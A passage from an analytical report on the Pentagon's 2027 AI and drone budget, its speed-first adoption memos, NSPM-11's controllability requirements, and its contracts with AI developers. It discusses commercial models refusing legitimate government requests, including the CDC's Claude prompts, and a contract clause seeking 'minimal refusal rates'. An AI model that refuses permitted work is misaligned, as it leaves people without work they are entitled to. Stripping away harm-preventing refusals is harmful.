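| Applying AI | 6.8 | Software, including commercial AI, and its integration into weapons and office systems |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 | Command and targeting software |
| AI research and development | 2.2 | New methods and capabilities |
| Other | 1.2 | Not itemised |

Less than 4% of the total goes to research. That share also covers development for military and business uses, so the amount for new science is probably smaller.

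The "sovereign AI arsenal" is mostly computing power that the government would own. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) argues that Pentagon offices waste money by buying separate clusters of AI chips as needs arise. It proposes a shared system, with regional data centres in the United States and abroad and container-sized ones for units in the field. Some of the money would pay for facilities that contractors own and run. The plan includes a "strategic training core", so some of the new capacity could be used to train models, but the Pentagon does not say how much.

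The Pentagon put $33.7 billion of the $46 billion under procurement, $12.3 billion under operations, and none under research and development. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports $4.2 billion because it counts only the procurement line that carries the programme's name. The other $29.5 billion of procurement is in a general line for "major equipment".

The Pentagon put all $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme in a research and development account, although much of it would buy equipment. The programme has five parts: $16.9 billion for buying drones, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", and $4.3 billion for people, training and upkeep.

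The money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office the Pentagon set up in 2025 to find and combine drone technology. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who works on the Pentagon's budget, said at a briefing that research money suited the group because drone technology changes within weeks. "You can buy items with research and development," he said, though usually not a large quantity of one item. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said at the same briefing that the drone money was all going into existing systems and technologies.

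Anyone who sorted the request by account would therefore count $53.6 billion of mostly existing technology as research and leave out the data centres, which could be more useful to AI researchers.

Published totals for drones differ because they include different items. The $54.0 billion for autonomous systems consists of $39.2 billion from Drone Dominance (everything except the defences against drones) and $14.8 billion from other programmes. The $54.6 billion total is the full request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is all of Drone Dominance plus about $1 billion from the regular budget.

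Two sources use the figure of $20.6 billion differently. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, uses it for all defences against drones, including the $14.4 billion within Drone Dominance. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) uses it for autonomous systems outside Drone Dominance. Both put the total for drones and defences against them at just over $74 billion.

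The Pentagon also requested $25.7 billion for science and technology, its category for earlier-stage research. This covers every field, including hypersonic weapons, batteries and nuclear power for bases. The Army's share would fall from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion, according to MeriTalk, while spending on finished drones would rise steeply.

### A request that depended on two bills

The administration asked for $1.1 trillion of the Pentagon's money through the yearly appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation. Nearly all of the growth in AI and drones was in the reconciliation part:

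| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Of which reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pentagon | $1.01 trillion (enacted) | $1.45 trillion | $350 billion |
| Sovereign AI | none | $46.0 billion | $46.0 billion |
| Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion (requested) | $54.0 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Defences against drones | $3.1 billion (requested) | $20.6 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million (received) | $54.6 billion | $53.6 billion |

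The last row overlaps with the two above it. Without reconciliation funding, the request for autonomous systems would be $14.8 billion, only about 10% more than the Pentagon sought a year earlier, and the sovereign AI programme would get nothing.

A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass one without Democratic votes if they stayed united. The one they passed in 2025 gave the Pentagon about $150 billion. But in spring 2026 Congress reserved a second bill, of about $72 billion, for immigration enforcement and the White House ballroom, according to Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026). Defence funding had to wait for a possible third bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* pointed out that Democrats would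 certainly block that bill if they won either chamber in the November elections.

Republicans who write the yearly spending bills were among the first to doubt the plan. *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reports that Senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, two leading appropriators, did not expect a third bill with defence money to pass. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) takes its title from Senate appropriators' description of the plan. Their House counterparts called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to *House GOP blasts Trump's 'risky' military funding strategy as Pentagon crisis deepens* (Raw Story, 2026).

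The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives several reasons against one-time funding. Companies invest their own money in research and factories when they expect steady orders, which a single payment doesn't assure. The administration had asked for $43.4 billion of one-time money to start multi-year munitions contracts, which the committee called "a contradiction in terms". Programmes funded through reconciliation also get no extension when Congress passes a stopgap budget. Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had obligated (legally committed) only half of the law's money.

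The last complaint soon became somewhat weaker. The Pentagon had obligated $142 billion by the end of September 2026, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by Breaking Defense. It must have committed much of that in the last few months before automatic cuts would have reduced the unobligated remainder. Appropriators also have their own interest in the dispute. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the armed services committees write the defence part of a reconciliation bill, so appropriators do not control money moved there.

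House leaders tried a smaller version in July, with $73 billion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Sivak and Touchberry's *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* (2026) reports that defence hawks in the Senate wanted far more. By August three of the four committees that handle the defence budget had finished their versions, and none of the three had taken up the $350 billion, according to McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

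The Senate appropriators' bill, published the same month, saves some of the programmes by moving nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the regular budget, according to the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The bill's total almost exactly matches the president's request for the regular budget, so the added money has to come from other programmes.

AI and drones get much less from this exchange than they would have from reconciliation. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group gets an extra $3 billion, about 6% of what it would have had. Most of the rest goes to munitions contracts ($40.6 billion), the Golden Dome missile shield ($9.4 billion) and the F-35 fighter ($5.7 billion). That leaves about $10 billion of the $69 billion. Even if all of that went to sovereign AI, it would cover less than a quarter of the $46 billion.

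Congress has so far passed only a stopgap for fiscal 2027, which freezes spending levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). A programme that had no money in 2026 gets none under the freeze. Hurst told reporters in September that some technology needed money at once because it was changing so fast, while other projects could wait for fiscal 2028 and more research (Breaking Defense, 2026).

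### Why AI software competes with training and repairs

The Pentagon pays for much of its AI software out of the same accounts as exercises, spare parts and flying hours. As Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Congress created a special appropriation for software a few years ago, but it is still a limited pilot, so commands buy most of their working software as subscriptions with operations and maintenance money. A commander who wants a better planning tool may have to give up some training or repairs to get it.

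Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and his article in War on the Rocks discloses that the company has a commercial interest in the funding he argues for.

The war with Iran made this competition much harder. The United States launched Operation Epic Fury on 28 February 2026, midway through a fiscal year whose budget had not allowed for it. Hurst told Congress in May that the war had cost $29 billion, a figure the Pentagon acknowledged was incomplete. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, later put the extra cost at $34–42 billion. The head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said the service was already cutting exercises, flight hours and recruit training. Such shortages normally appear in September, the last month of the fiscal year.

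In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. The Pentagon's share included $17.3 billion for operations and $21 billion for munitions. Lackey found no line for the AI software that two presidential directives, also issued in June, ordered agencies to adopt. The nearest was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail. He wants Congress to add a dedicated line, though he grants that emergency bills seldom contain such narrow ones.

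His account of how commands buy software is convincing, and it holds whoever the seller is. The damage to AI adoption is harder to judge, because the cuts Caudle described fell on training and flying. More money for operations would help either way. The House appropriators' bill provides $335 billion for operations and maintenance, $41 billion more than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The bill would also let the defence secretary cut $1 billion across the Pentagon on the assumption, which the Democrats call false, that AI tools will save that much.

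A shortage of operations money mainly slows adoption. A command that cannot afford a planning tool this year uses an older one, while the developer of the underlying model continues its research with money from other customers.

### Defence money beside company money

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1% of the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to invest in 2026.

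The whole $58.5 billion request for AI and joint command and control would equal about 8% of the companies' total spending, which is no longer a trivial share. But Congress has not provided the money, and $46 billion of it would be spread over several years.

These percentages compare different kinds of spending. Not all of the companies' capital expenditure is for AI. If only half were, the Pentagon's percentages would double to about 0.2% and 16%. The $200 million figures are ceilings, and the Pentagon may pay much less. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* finds significant growth in federal AI contracts, but there too, the stated value of contracts can grow much faster than payments.

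Comparing only research spending is fairer, and the companies still spend more. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic alone spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research in 2025, not counting researchers' pay. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for AI research, across all its offices, is about half that.

The Pentagon also provides little of the developers' income. If OpenAI had received the full $200 million in the third quarter of 2026, the money would have been 2% of that quarter's revenue, and the company would have spent only part of it on research.

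### Other ways to speed up research

Because the Pentagon's direct payments are so small, any large effect it has on the pace of research must be indirect. It could promise future orders, build data centres, support chipmaking, pay universities or finance young companies. There is some evidence for each route, but most of it comes from earlier decades or from outside frontier AI.

The prospect of orders can draw private money into research, as it did for DARPA's pilot's assistant in the 1980s. Senate appropriators make the same argument about munitions today. The argument should apply best where the military is the main customer, as with software that lets groups of armed drones work together. The $16.9 billion for buying drones, officially titled "Asset Purchases and Industrial Signal", is partly meant to signal demand to manufacturers. It is a weak signal because it was one-time money that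 now looks unlikely to arrive.

Businesses and consumers contribute far more to a frontier developer's revenue than the Pentagon does. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than $5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, over 25 times the full value of one Pentagon contract. Having the military as a customer might still reassure investors or other cautious buyers, but no one has measured how much this adds to research budgets.

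A very large sum would most likely affect research through data centres. If the Pentagon bought $46 billion of computing power and let researchers train models on part of it, some projects that now have no chips could go ahead. Contractors could also build facilities sooner if they had a government tenant. While chips are scarce, however, a large government order could take them from private developers as easily as add to the supply. It would speed up research overall only if chipmakers expanded in response, or if military researchers used the chips better than the companies would have.

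Companies have also proposed data centres on military bases, where land may be easier to find. House appropriators added a requirement to scrutinise such projects (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

The Pentagon's plans for chips are only partly about AI. Its reconciliation request included $23.6 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government finance industries it needs for defence. The chip work covers high-power devices, chips that resist radiation, and secure advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. Packaging also matters for AI data centres, but the other two are mainly for weapons and satellites. The same money would also fund missiles, batteries and metal parts. AI hardware is one of many interests listed for a proposed $1 billion investment fund.

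Government loans could have more effect. The Office of Strategic Capital, the Pentagon's internal investment bank, can already lend up to $200 billion under the 2025 law. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $20 billion in "credit subsidy", the money a government sets aside for the expected cost of its loans. If that were enough for the full $200 billion, each dollar from Congress would support ten dollars of lending. That much lending would equal more than a quarter of the four technology companies' investment in 2026. But the office lends for supply chains and critical technologies in general, and the budget papers earmark none of the money for AI developers.

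University grants have the best historical record, since DARPA's grants built much of the field that companies later took over. Grants can still produce useful methods and new researchers, but they take years to work, and academics are short of computing power. Not all of the $2.2 billion for AI research goes to universities, and the planned cut in Army science suggests that their funding may shrink.

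Pentagon funding for start-ups has a mixed record. DARPA's desert races advanced driverless cars cheaply, but private investors had to fund the rest of their development. Private investors have also put large sums into defence technology companies, most of which rely on government contracts to repay them. According to Lackey, the sector gets less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract dollars. The Defense Innovation Unit's $956 million request would pay for prototypes of products with both civilian and military uses. That could keep some young companies in business long enough to find other customers, but it is much less than investors give a single frontier developer.

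Many observers would say that the military follows commercial AI rather than leading it. Project Maven began with image recognition that companies already had, and companies now build nearly all notable models for markets in which the armed forces are a minor customer. The 2027 budget request has three times as much for applying AI, including commercial products, as for AI research. Senate appropriators complain of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies", which would be surprising if the Pentagon were driving the technology forward.

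This view fits the evidence better for frontier models. If the Pentagon cancelled all four contracts, the developers would lose very little of their research money, and the people who test their models would gain hardly any time. By contrast, Pentagon money probably does determine much of the pace of work on military autonomy, because few civilian customers want drone swarms or defences against them. This is so even when the underlying AI comes from commercial laboratories.

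## How Pentagon orders and buying rules reward speed

Congress has not settled the Pentagon's 2027 budget, but the department's leaders could change how staff choose, approve and use AI without waiting for new money. In a strategy memo issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the department to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). On 5 June President Trump signed a wider memorandum for all national security agencies. Both documents are mainly about adopting AI, but they could also affect research through the companies that supply the models.

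### Monthly reports and a board that waives rules

Hegseth chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should work:

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI, such as drone swarms |
| Agent Network | Build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to help commanders, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
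| Ender's Foundry | Speed up simulations of combat against enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence less static and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give leading commercial models to three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work |

Each project has a single accountable leader, who shows progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The leaders had six months, until 9 July, to hold a first demonstration of the system with its intended users. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had to name at least three projects to follow the same pattern. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) ranks this larger group of projects "by speed and impact".

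Hegseth told the CDAO to measure how quickly each project puts systems into use and how quickly it can update them. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that, in a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters, Hegseth gave the office 30 days to define these measures and said they would become benchmarks for programmes across the department. The CDAO also measures how much people use a system and what difference it makes to missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those results. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

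These measures give project leaders a reason to hurry. Suppose a leader spends two months on extra tests and finds a fault. The next two monthly reports will show the delay but not the accident that the tests prevented. A measure of mission impact could eventually count against a system that fails, but only after soldiers have used it. Hegseth argues that failing early helps a team learn. He is probably right about office software, where mistakes are usually cheap and easy to correct.

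A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly to deal with rules that delay projects. It can waive any requirement not set by law, and it passes other obstacles to more senior officials. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes security approvals, contracting, and testing and certification. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, noted in comments published by WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace a waived one.

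The board has no power over the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed three weeks before the memo. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Many promote faster adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards for its use of AI and to set up a team that assesses models. The board therefore cannot remove the duty to have standards, but it could treat details that exist only in Pentagon policy as rules it can waive.

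### What Hegseth may have meant by "alignment"

Hegseth's central claim in the memo is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment". If he used the word as AI researchers do, he accepted a greater chance that AI systems would behave in ways nobody wanted, in return for having them sooner.

Hegseth may instead have meant agreement between offices. The two related words in the memo both refer to policies that match. He describes his orders as "aligned with" the president's AI plan, and he wants existing guidance revised so that it "aligns with" the memo. The orders that follow also deal with colleagues who hold things up, for instance by refusing to share data. On this reading, he was telling staff not to wait until everyone agreed. The wording allows either meaning, but this one fits the rest of the memo somewhat better.

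Either way, the memo wants staff to deploy a system before they have settled every doubt about it. Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk, so his claim is a judgement. It is more convincing for some systems than for others, but the memo applies the same rule to chatbots and to systems that suggest targets. A chatbot that fills in a travel form wrongly wastes a few minutes, and a long delay in giving it to three million people could easily waste more time. A system that suggests the wrong target can cause deaths, which no later update will undo.

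Pentagon officials have kept to this position. In September the department's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

### New models within 30 days

Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that are "months or years old". He ordered the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and he made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

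The rule favours suppliers that release often, even over rivals that also meet the deadline but release less often. Suppose one company releases a model every two months and another once a year, and the Pentagon deploys each model exactly 30 days after its release. The first company's deployed model will always be between one and three months old, while the second's will be up to 13 months old before it is replaced. A buyer who wants the newest model will choose the first company, unless the second's model is much better.

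Frequent releases also mean more work for the people who check them. If a supplier released a new model every two months and each took 30 days to check, they would spend about half the year on that supplier alone, and the Pentagon plans to use several.

The 30 days begin at public release, so a developer can hold a model back for safety tests without missing the deadline, though it could lose business to a rival whose newer model is already on sale. The rule puts more direct pressure on the Pentagon's own checks and on outside researchers, who first get to examine a model in the weeks after release and may find faults that its developer missed.

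Speed can help safety too. A newer model may make fewer mistakes or resist attacks better than the one it replaces, so a slow approval process can leave staff with the worse version.

Until now approvals have taken much longer than 30 days. Before software can run on a military network, it needs an authorization to operate, a formal decision that its security risks are acceptable. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that this routinely takes three to six months or more in the Army, Navy and Air Force. With a release every two months, one to three newer models would come out before staff approved the first. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, points out that the Barrier Removal Board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. He wants a standing route to approval instead, with more checks for riskier systems, so that one service could accept a model that another had already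 tested. That would save time by removing repeated work without dropping tests.

ChatGPT's arrival shows how far practice was from the rule in 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that the product would come to the Pentagon's AI website. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It opened on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. A former defence official described the security checks as "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency built a separate environment for the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looked for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

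Hegseth said in January that Grok, xAI's model, would go live that month, but it missed that date and arrived on the same day as ChatGPT. Both were first installations, which take more work than updates, so later versions should arrive faster. But the delays suggest that security officials did not simply defer to the timetable.

### The president's memorandum of June 2026

Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which has four "pillars" of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. For adoption, agencies must make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". Trump gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers. He also asked for a plan to provide more computing power and told agencies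 to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit AI specialists. Adaptation means agencies should start from commercial or open-source AI and build their own only where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

The assurance pillar comes closer to a safety standard than anything in Hegseth's memo. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and Trump's memorandum defines each term:

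| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended conditions |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives |
| Controllability | People can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary |

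Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment. If Hegseth used "alignment" in that technical sense, the president has since told the Pentagon to insist on something it treats as less urgent than speed in its own strategy.

Trump ordered agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities and told the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. He also asked for an update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and, if Congress funds it, a test range for national security AI.

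Another assurance duty could slow some safety work. Agencies must prevent suppliers from disabling a system or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation. But a developer that finds a dangerous fault would also need approval for any fix that materially changed the system, so the duty's effect on safety depends on how quickly officials can respond.

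The accountability pillar forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying those limits.

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum. Under Biden, the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology tested frontier models with developers who volunteered, and the government sought shared international norms. Trump's approach moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of their contracts, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

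Critics see mainly a loss of safeguards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The timetable gives the critics some support, because Trump cancelled the old memorandum and its associated guidance at once but gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems.

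Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the assurance duties are the more important part. He argues that the government depends on a technology it did not build and cannot easily give up, so it has to adopt AI quickly and also build the means to trust it. Agencies would test a system before use, monitor it while it runs and cut it off if it goes wrong. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the responsible parts.

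The duties are useful because they give a tester official grounds for objecting to a system that nobody can control. Lawyers at Crowell (2026) also expect all four pillars to become contract requirements. But Trump did not say how reliable or controllable a system has to be, and Nguyen himself warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Speed already has a 30-day target and a monthly report, but reliability will have comparable figures only if officials include them in the new testing methods.

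### GenAI.mil and the first demonstrations

GenAI.mil has spread faster than any of the other projects. The Pentagon opened it on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and now also offers ChatGPT and Grok. All three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified work, though Hegseth's goal was access at every level of classification. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the plan included Anthropic's Claude until the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on its use.

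The Pentagon had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, according to its chief technology officer, Emil Michael (DefenseScoop, 2026). At the end of August 2026, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026). About three weeks later, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week. ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted the extra users, but the two figures may also count different things. The CDAO, for example, has published the number of people who "have used" the site at any time.

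Many of these people seem to use it lightly. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gave totals of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts in May. That averages about 44 prompts per user, or one every four days since the launch, though many users had joined later. Staff also built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to TechRadar, and ran about 25,000 sessions a day with them. Each agent therefore ran about once every four days on average, so many were probably experiments.

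The Pentagon cited to Congress, as evidence of results, an exercise order that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps wrote with GenAI.mil. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, four to six times as fast as the six to nine months a much larger staff would normally need, according to Military Times (2026). But the Pentagon picked the example, and the times alone do not show whether the order was as good as one written the usual way.

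Swarm Forge held its first demonstration within days of Hegseth's memo. At Camp Blanding in Florida, a single operator commanded three types of armed drone, which struck inflatable tanks almost simultaneously, an official told DefenseScoop. The CDAO chose 25 companies for a second event in June, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. Lockheed Martin says it showed both offensive and defensive swarms there.

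The Pentagon also announced Agent Network in June. Its agents search intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves and that they will be rigorously tested. The CDAO plans to deploy the first targeting agents within the project's first year.

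Progress on the other four projects (Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal, Project Grant and Enterprise Agents) is harder to judge. In its summer overview of all seven, Potomac Officers Club could describe these four only by their aims. Some of that work may be secret, but the Pentagon has publicly shown much more of its chatbots and drones than of the rest of the programme.

### A command for autonomous warfare

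On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone work. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operating capability, when it could begin limited work. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners intend to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January.

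Congress must pass a law to create a new combatant command of this kind. The planners say that if it does not do so in time, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. The headquarters might then open on schedule, but probably with less authority than he wants. Delegating powers would not replace the drone money the Pentagon requested through reconciliation.

### From faster adoption to faster research

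Customers can speed up later research by paying for it, reporting what goes wrong or supplying data, though none of these orders makes a model more capable by itself.

Pentagon demand for frontier models is too small to matter much. The 30-day rule gives developers a reason to prepare their secure military versions earlier, but little reason to change their main release schedule.

Feedback from GenAI.mil probably adds little as well. The Pentagon keeps its versions separate from the commercial ones, which limits what developers can learn from them. The developers already have far more users elsewhere, and office staff who fill in forms run into much the same problems as civilians.

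Data could be more valuable. Hegseth wants to give companies, among others, access to records from two decades of military and intelligence operations, which he says no other military can match. Such records could help train systems that recognise vehicles or plan supply routes, but secrecy will keep most of them out of commercial models. Courtney explains that even within the armed forces, the services label and store their data differently, so engineers often have to rework one service's records before another can train a model on them.

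These effects should be stronger for drones, where the military is the main customer. Companies that bring a swarm to Camp Blanding can watch it fail, change the software and try again, and Hegseth wants users' feedback to reach developers within days. The CDAO says that Swarm Forge took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. Because developers improve drones as the military uses them, faster adoption leads fairly directly to faster research. An Autonomous Warfare Command with its own buying powers would strengthen this connection, because one customer would place the orders and hold the test results and much of the data.

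## Contracts with AI companies and the dispute over limits on use

The Pentagon can field new models within 30 days only if their developers supply them on terms it accepts. Four developers signed contracts with it in 2025. By March 2026 it had cut off one of them, Anthropic, which would not allow two uses of its models. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon's penalties were legal.

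### What the companies agreed to do

In July 2025 the CDAO announced contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million over two years, which is far less than the industry's own spending. The companies were to develop workflows for AI agents, but Albon (2025) notes in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not name the missions. The Pentagon used "other transaction" agreements for prototypes, which fall outside most federal purchasing rules and have a company build and test a system before the military decides whether to buy it at scale.

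In September 2026, The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that it obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies promised prototypes for work ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

Under these contracts, each company gives the Pentagon access to its best models, advice on AI strategy and forecasts of what later models will be able to do. In return, it can receive test datasets based on military tasks, and briefings on missions, threats and the Pentagon's plans for AI. All four contracts list "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" as an aim, in areas such as cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The contracts link military use to research more directly than GenAI.mil does, because a developer with a set of hard test problems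 can train a model to solve them. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they have used what they learned this way to improve their commercial models.

The companies also agreed to run exercises that forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the dangers of its own products. She is right about the conflict of interest, but developers see a new model before anyone else does, so the Pentagon would know less without their forecasts. The Pentagon needs people outside the companies to check those forecasts.

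In an amendment of 27 February 2026, OpenAI also agreed to embed engineers with military staff, including at the combatant commands that direct operations, to help them install and use its system. An engineer on site can notice faults quickly and can also help a command find more uses for the model. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight".

### A request for fewer refusals

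One version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, commits the company to testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the contract defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines a request, usually on safety grounds. The Intercept revealed the wording in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

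OpenAI says it never agreed to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

Some evidence suggests that the document with the disputed phrase was final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files it received were marked as drafts. On 6 February OpenAI signed a document accepting the contents of a version numbered P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document with the disputed phrase was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours and said days later that the document was not the final version. When The Intercept published its article, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had produced the version they say they signed. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)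 The Pentagon evidently wanted such a model, but it has not been proven that OpenAI ever promised one.

Khlaaf thinks that minimal refusal probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean removing only the refusals that get in the way of legitimate government work. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for a drone strike, which is sensible when a stranger asks but doesn't help an air force planner. Civilian agencies run into the same problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement.

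The disputed wording mentions only the refusal rate, which a developer could lower by removing refusals that prevent harm along with those that only get in the way. A careful contract would therefore list the kinds of request the model should stop refusing.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In February 2026 it was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, through a partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The fullest public account of how the relationship broke down is Judge Rita Lin's order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

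The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy memo later required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

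Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given how grave a mistake could be. He also raised reliability in his case on surveillance, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but his main argument there was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, government agencies can buy some location records from data brokers. Analysts working by hand could follow only a few people in such records, while a model could assemble profiles of millions. Each purchase might be legal even if most people would call the result mass surveillance.

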